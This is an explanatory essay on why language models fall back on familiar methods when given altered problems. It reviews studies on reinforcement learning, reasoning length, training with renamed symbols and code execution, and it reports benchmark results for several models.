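Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show in a simple case why reinforcement learning leads to longer and better reasoning. They trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. Changing any one number changes the answer, so learning to give the answer immediately is very hard. A quarter of the training examples included the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the models still answered immediately by default and were right half the time, no better than guessing.

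The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The long answers were almost always right, while the short ones were right half the time. If 25% of the attempts are long, their share of the correct answers is

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

A model retrained on only its correct answers would write long answers 40% of the time, then 57% after a second round and 73% after a third. In the experiments, accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the models wrote out every step by default. This method was already in the training data, though rare, and reinforcement learning made it common.

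Extra reasoning also helps with some instructions that go against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such questions in English and Chinese. One asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, and another asks the model to get exactly five of ten easy questions right. On the English questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% and the non-thinking version 40%. The difference was largest on questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers and on those that asked for unusual formats. On each of these two types, the thinking version scored about 58% and the non-thinking version about 22%.

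A model can also have a useful way of reasoning and not use it. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models sums in base 7. For 66 + 50, one model answered 116, the base-10 answer, instead of 146. When the researchers made its chain of thought begin with "Okay", it converted the numbers, checked its work and got 146. This opening improved results on such sums by up to 60%.

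The word is unrelated to arithmetic, but it cues a long, self-checking chain of thought because it usually precedes one in the models' training text. On questions about capital cities, the same opening made results worse. One model that had correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece reasoned its way to Thessaloniki instead. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' choice of strategy depends more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may choose better.

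### How it can entrench a habit

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on their altered mathematics problems and on 80 altered puzzles. Each cell below gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% / 30% | 47% / 31% | 68% / 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% / 21% | 54% / 23% | 65% / 38% |
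| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 46% / 40% | 47% / 38% | 54% / 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% / 47% | 36% / 32% | 73% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% / 46% | 50% / 48% | 66% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 46% / 42% | 41% / 35% | 30% / 38% |

Reasoning rarely helped, and it hurt the Qwen3 models badly. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

The chains of thought show how the models came to disregard the new condition. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model took this to mean temporary infertility and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. Another puzzle said it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model dismissed this as a typo. Jang and colleagues describe three patterns: trying one interpretation after another, distrusting the input, and attending to only part of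 the instructions.

They also measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer in meaning to the original solution or to the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. In the wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on, so the models had used the extra length to pursue the old method.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered AIME problems from 30% to 51% but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 73% to 29%. Many of the altered problems evidently needed less work than the originals, and stopping early gave the model less opportunity to turn them back into the originals.

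These results seem to conflict with the Unpuzzles study, where reasoning models such as o1 did much better than GPT-4o. But that study compared different models, and a newer model may be better for many reasons. Jang and colleagues' test also has weaknesses. Its 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a few unusually hard ones could change the averages a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini helped check the altered mathematics problems but solved only 19% of those from AIME. This may be because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but some of the answer keys could also be wrong, even though a person reviewed them.

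*Inverse IFEval* gives independent evidence of the same problem. One question describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for their total over 20 days. The total is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good response points out that none is right. On flawed questions like this, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% in English and 17% in Chinese, while the non-thinking version scored 35% and 45%. However, two other reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, scored 63% and 66% in English. The weakness therefore depends on how developers train a model and does not come with reasoning in general.

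A likely cause is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever worked on the training problems. If nearly all of these have an answer and suit the standard method, training rarely rewards checking whether the method applies. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in an artificial task. Each problem was a set of linked equations, and the first step was to choose between two branches, only one of which led to the requested variable. The training solutions showed the right branch but not how to find it. Small models trained on them became very confident in their choices, including the wrong ones. When the solutions also gave the reason for each choice, one model got 93% right on the first attempt and 99% within two attempts.

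Long inputs can also make a model use less of its available reasoning budget. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages of Shakespeare before olympiad problems. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400 on average, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related test with Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first proposed answer became 12% shorter, while the reasoning after it, where most checking happens, became 36% shorter. Prompts and extra training did little to prevent this.

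The drop in accuracy varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less about science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same chat, yet lost only about one point of accuracy. None of the problems broke a learned pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that shortcut answers became more common, though a model that checks less has fewer chances to catch them.

### Training on altered examples

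Jerry Wei, who led the experiments with flipped labels, also tried to train models to rely less on what labels usually mean. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues replaced labels such as "positive" in 22 sets of classification tasks with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. They also removed the instructions, so a model could work out the task only from the examples in the prompt.

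The training never included reversed labels, yet it improved the models' ability to follow them by 26.5 to 34 percentage points. This only brought average accuracy up to about the level of guessing, because the models had started far below it. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels.

Later studies compared this kind of change with reinforcement learning (RL). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Before training on the game, the model succeeded 11.5% of the time under the new values. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, lowered this to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15%.

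In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this difference to the training examples. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

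To find out why, the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but made the game accept the old ones. The model then solved 93%. It could still play but was not using the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Next, the researchers gave the moves random new names in every training example and stated in the prompt what each name meant.

| Training | Usual names | New names | Usual names, larger grid, two boxes |
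|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Chain of thought, fixed names | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Chain of thought, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed names | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied names nearly eliminated the failure on renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Similarly, in the card game, training with varied card values raised the Qwen model's success rate from about 24% to 70% when the picture cards counted as 5 or 7. When they took values above 10, which the training never used, success stayed below 10% unless the model also learned from examples with a chain of thought. The varied values taught the model to read the rule, and the chain-of-thought examples helped it calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

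Supervised training still relied on reinforcement learning here, because the chains of thought came from another model trained with reinforcement learning on these games. Lin and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its test scores, which probably inflates the results for all the methods. But the rise from 0% to at least 84% is far too large for this selection to explain.

The kind of variation in training seems to matter more than the amount. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) trained models on disrupted instructions and reported gains as small as half a percentage point. Noise may teach a model to tolerate bad wording, but a renamed move changes the correct output, so the model has to read the instruction. Training too long on the same examples can make a model less robust to changes in wording. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning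 Tasks* (2025), an overtrained model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 76.4% to an average of 72.4% when the prompt included a neutral opening phrase, such as a promise to work through the problem together.

The method works best when developers know which features will change. They can rename every move in a game, but they can't list every condition that might invalidate a familiar approach. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) proposes a broader mix of changes for training tool-using agents, adding errors, unsolvable situations and renamed symbols partway through tasks.

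### Running code

Code helps when a model has the right method but can't carry it out reliably on its own. This is why coding agents did much better in Brainfuck when they could generate it with Python. Code should also remove most errors in base-9 sums, since Python can convert the numbers exactly.

Running code does not help if the model puts the wrong method into the program. For 27 + 35 in base 9, `27 + 35` always returns 62, which is correct in base 10 but not in base 9. The environmental science traps show this in practice, because every answer came from a program. In the two-ball problem, most runs calculated the old formula correctly and got the wrong speed.

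Whether running code helps depends on the program the model writes. In the locker problem, a program that counts the square numbers up to 100 gives 10 however many people walk past. A program that simulates opening and closing the lockers gives 50, if it stops after two people. The simulation depends less on a remembered argument, but the model still has to copy the changed condition into it. No published experiment seems to isolate how much of the default-altered gap disappears when a model can run code.

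Whether a model uses code may be a learned habit. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on mathematics solutions, half of them written in words and half in Python. When each problem appeared in only one form, the models strongly preferred either words or code on each new question. Their choices stayed more balanced when every problem appeared in both forms.

### The newest models

There seem to be no published results on altered puzzles for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. The closest result is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on short questions that redefine a word or symbol.

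Related tests from 2026 show less even progress. On a Scale Labs leaderboard for long software engineering tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4. HiL-Bench, another benchmark on the same site, tests whether agents notice that they lack information and ask a suitable question. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, and the best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7. HiL-Bench tests a skill similar to handling changed rules, since the agent has to notice that it can't go ahead as usual, although the benchmark doesn't change any rules.

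Scores on trick questions have risen quickly. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions about everyday situations and misleading wording, o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4%. Nine people averaged 83.7%, but that group is too small for a precise comparison. SimpleBench has no matched ordinary versions of its questions, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors come from learned patterns.

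### New proofs and simple mistakes

In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A system that only repeated solutions from its training data could not have done this. Models of the same generation failed to account for a car having to be at the car wash, but that task differs from the unit distance problem in several ways.

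An open problem has no known solution for a model to recite from its training data. The model may start with familiar methods, but those have already failed. With an altered version of an easy question, however, the model can immediately recite the answer to the original, which is complete and fluent but wrong.

In mathematics, one successful attempt is also enough, while reliability depends on every attempt. A model with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99 to the power of 500). The same model could get an easy question right 98% of the time and still give a wrong answer to about 10 of 500 people who ask it.

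This works for proofs because mathematicians or software can check them and throw out the failures. Someone who asks an everyday question usually gets one answer and has no similar way to check it. A hard problem also prompts a long search with many checks, whereas a question that looks easy may get a quick reply, as the base-7 sums did.

Success in research also doesn't show that a model will notice when a familiar method stops applying. The programs that used the old formula for the two balls ran without any error that might have prompted a check of the formula.
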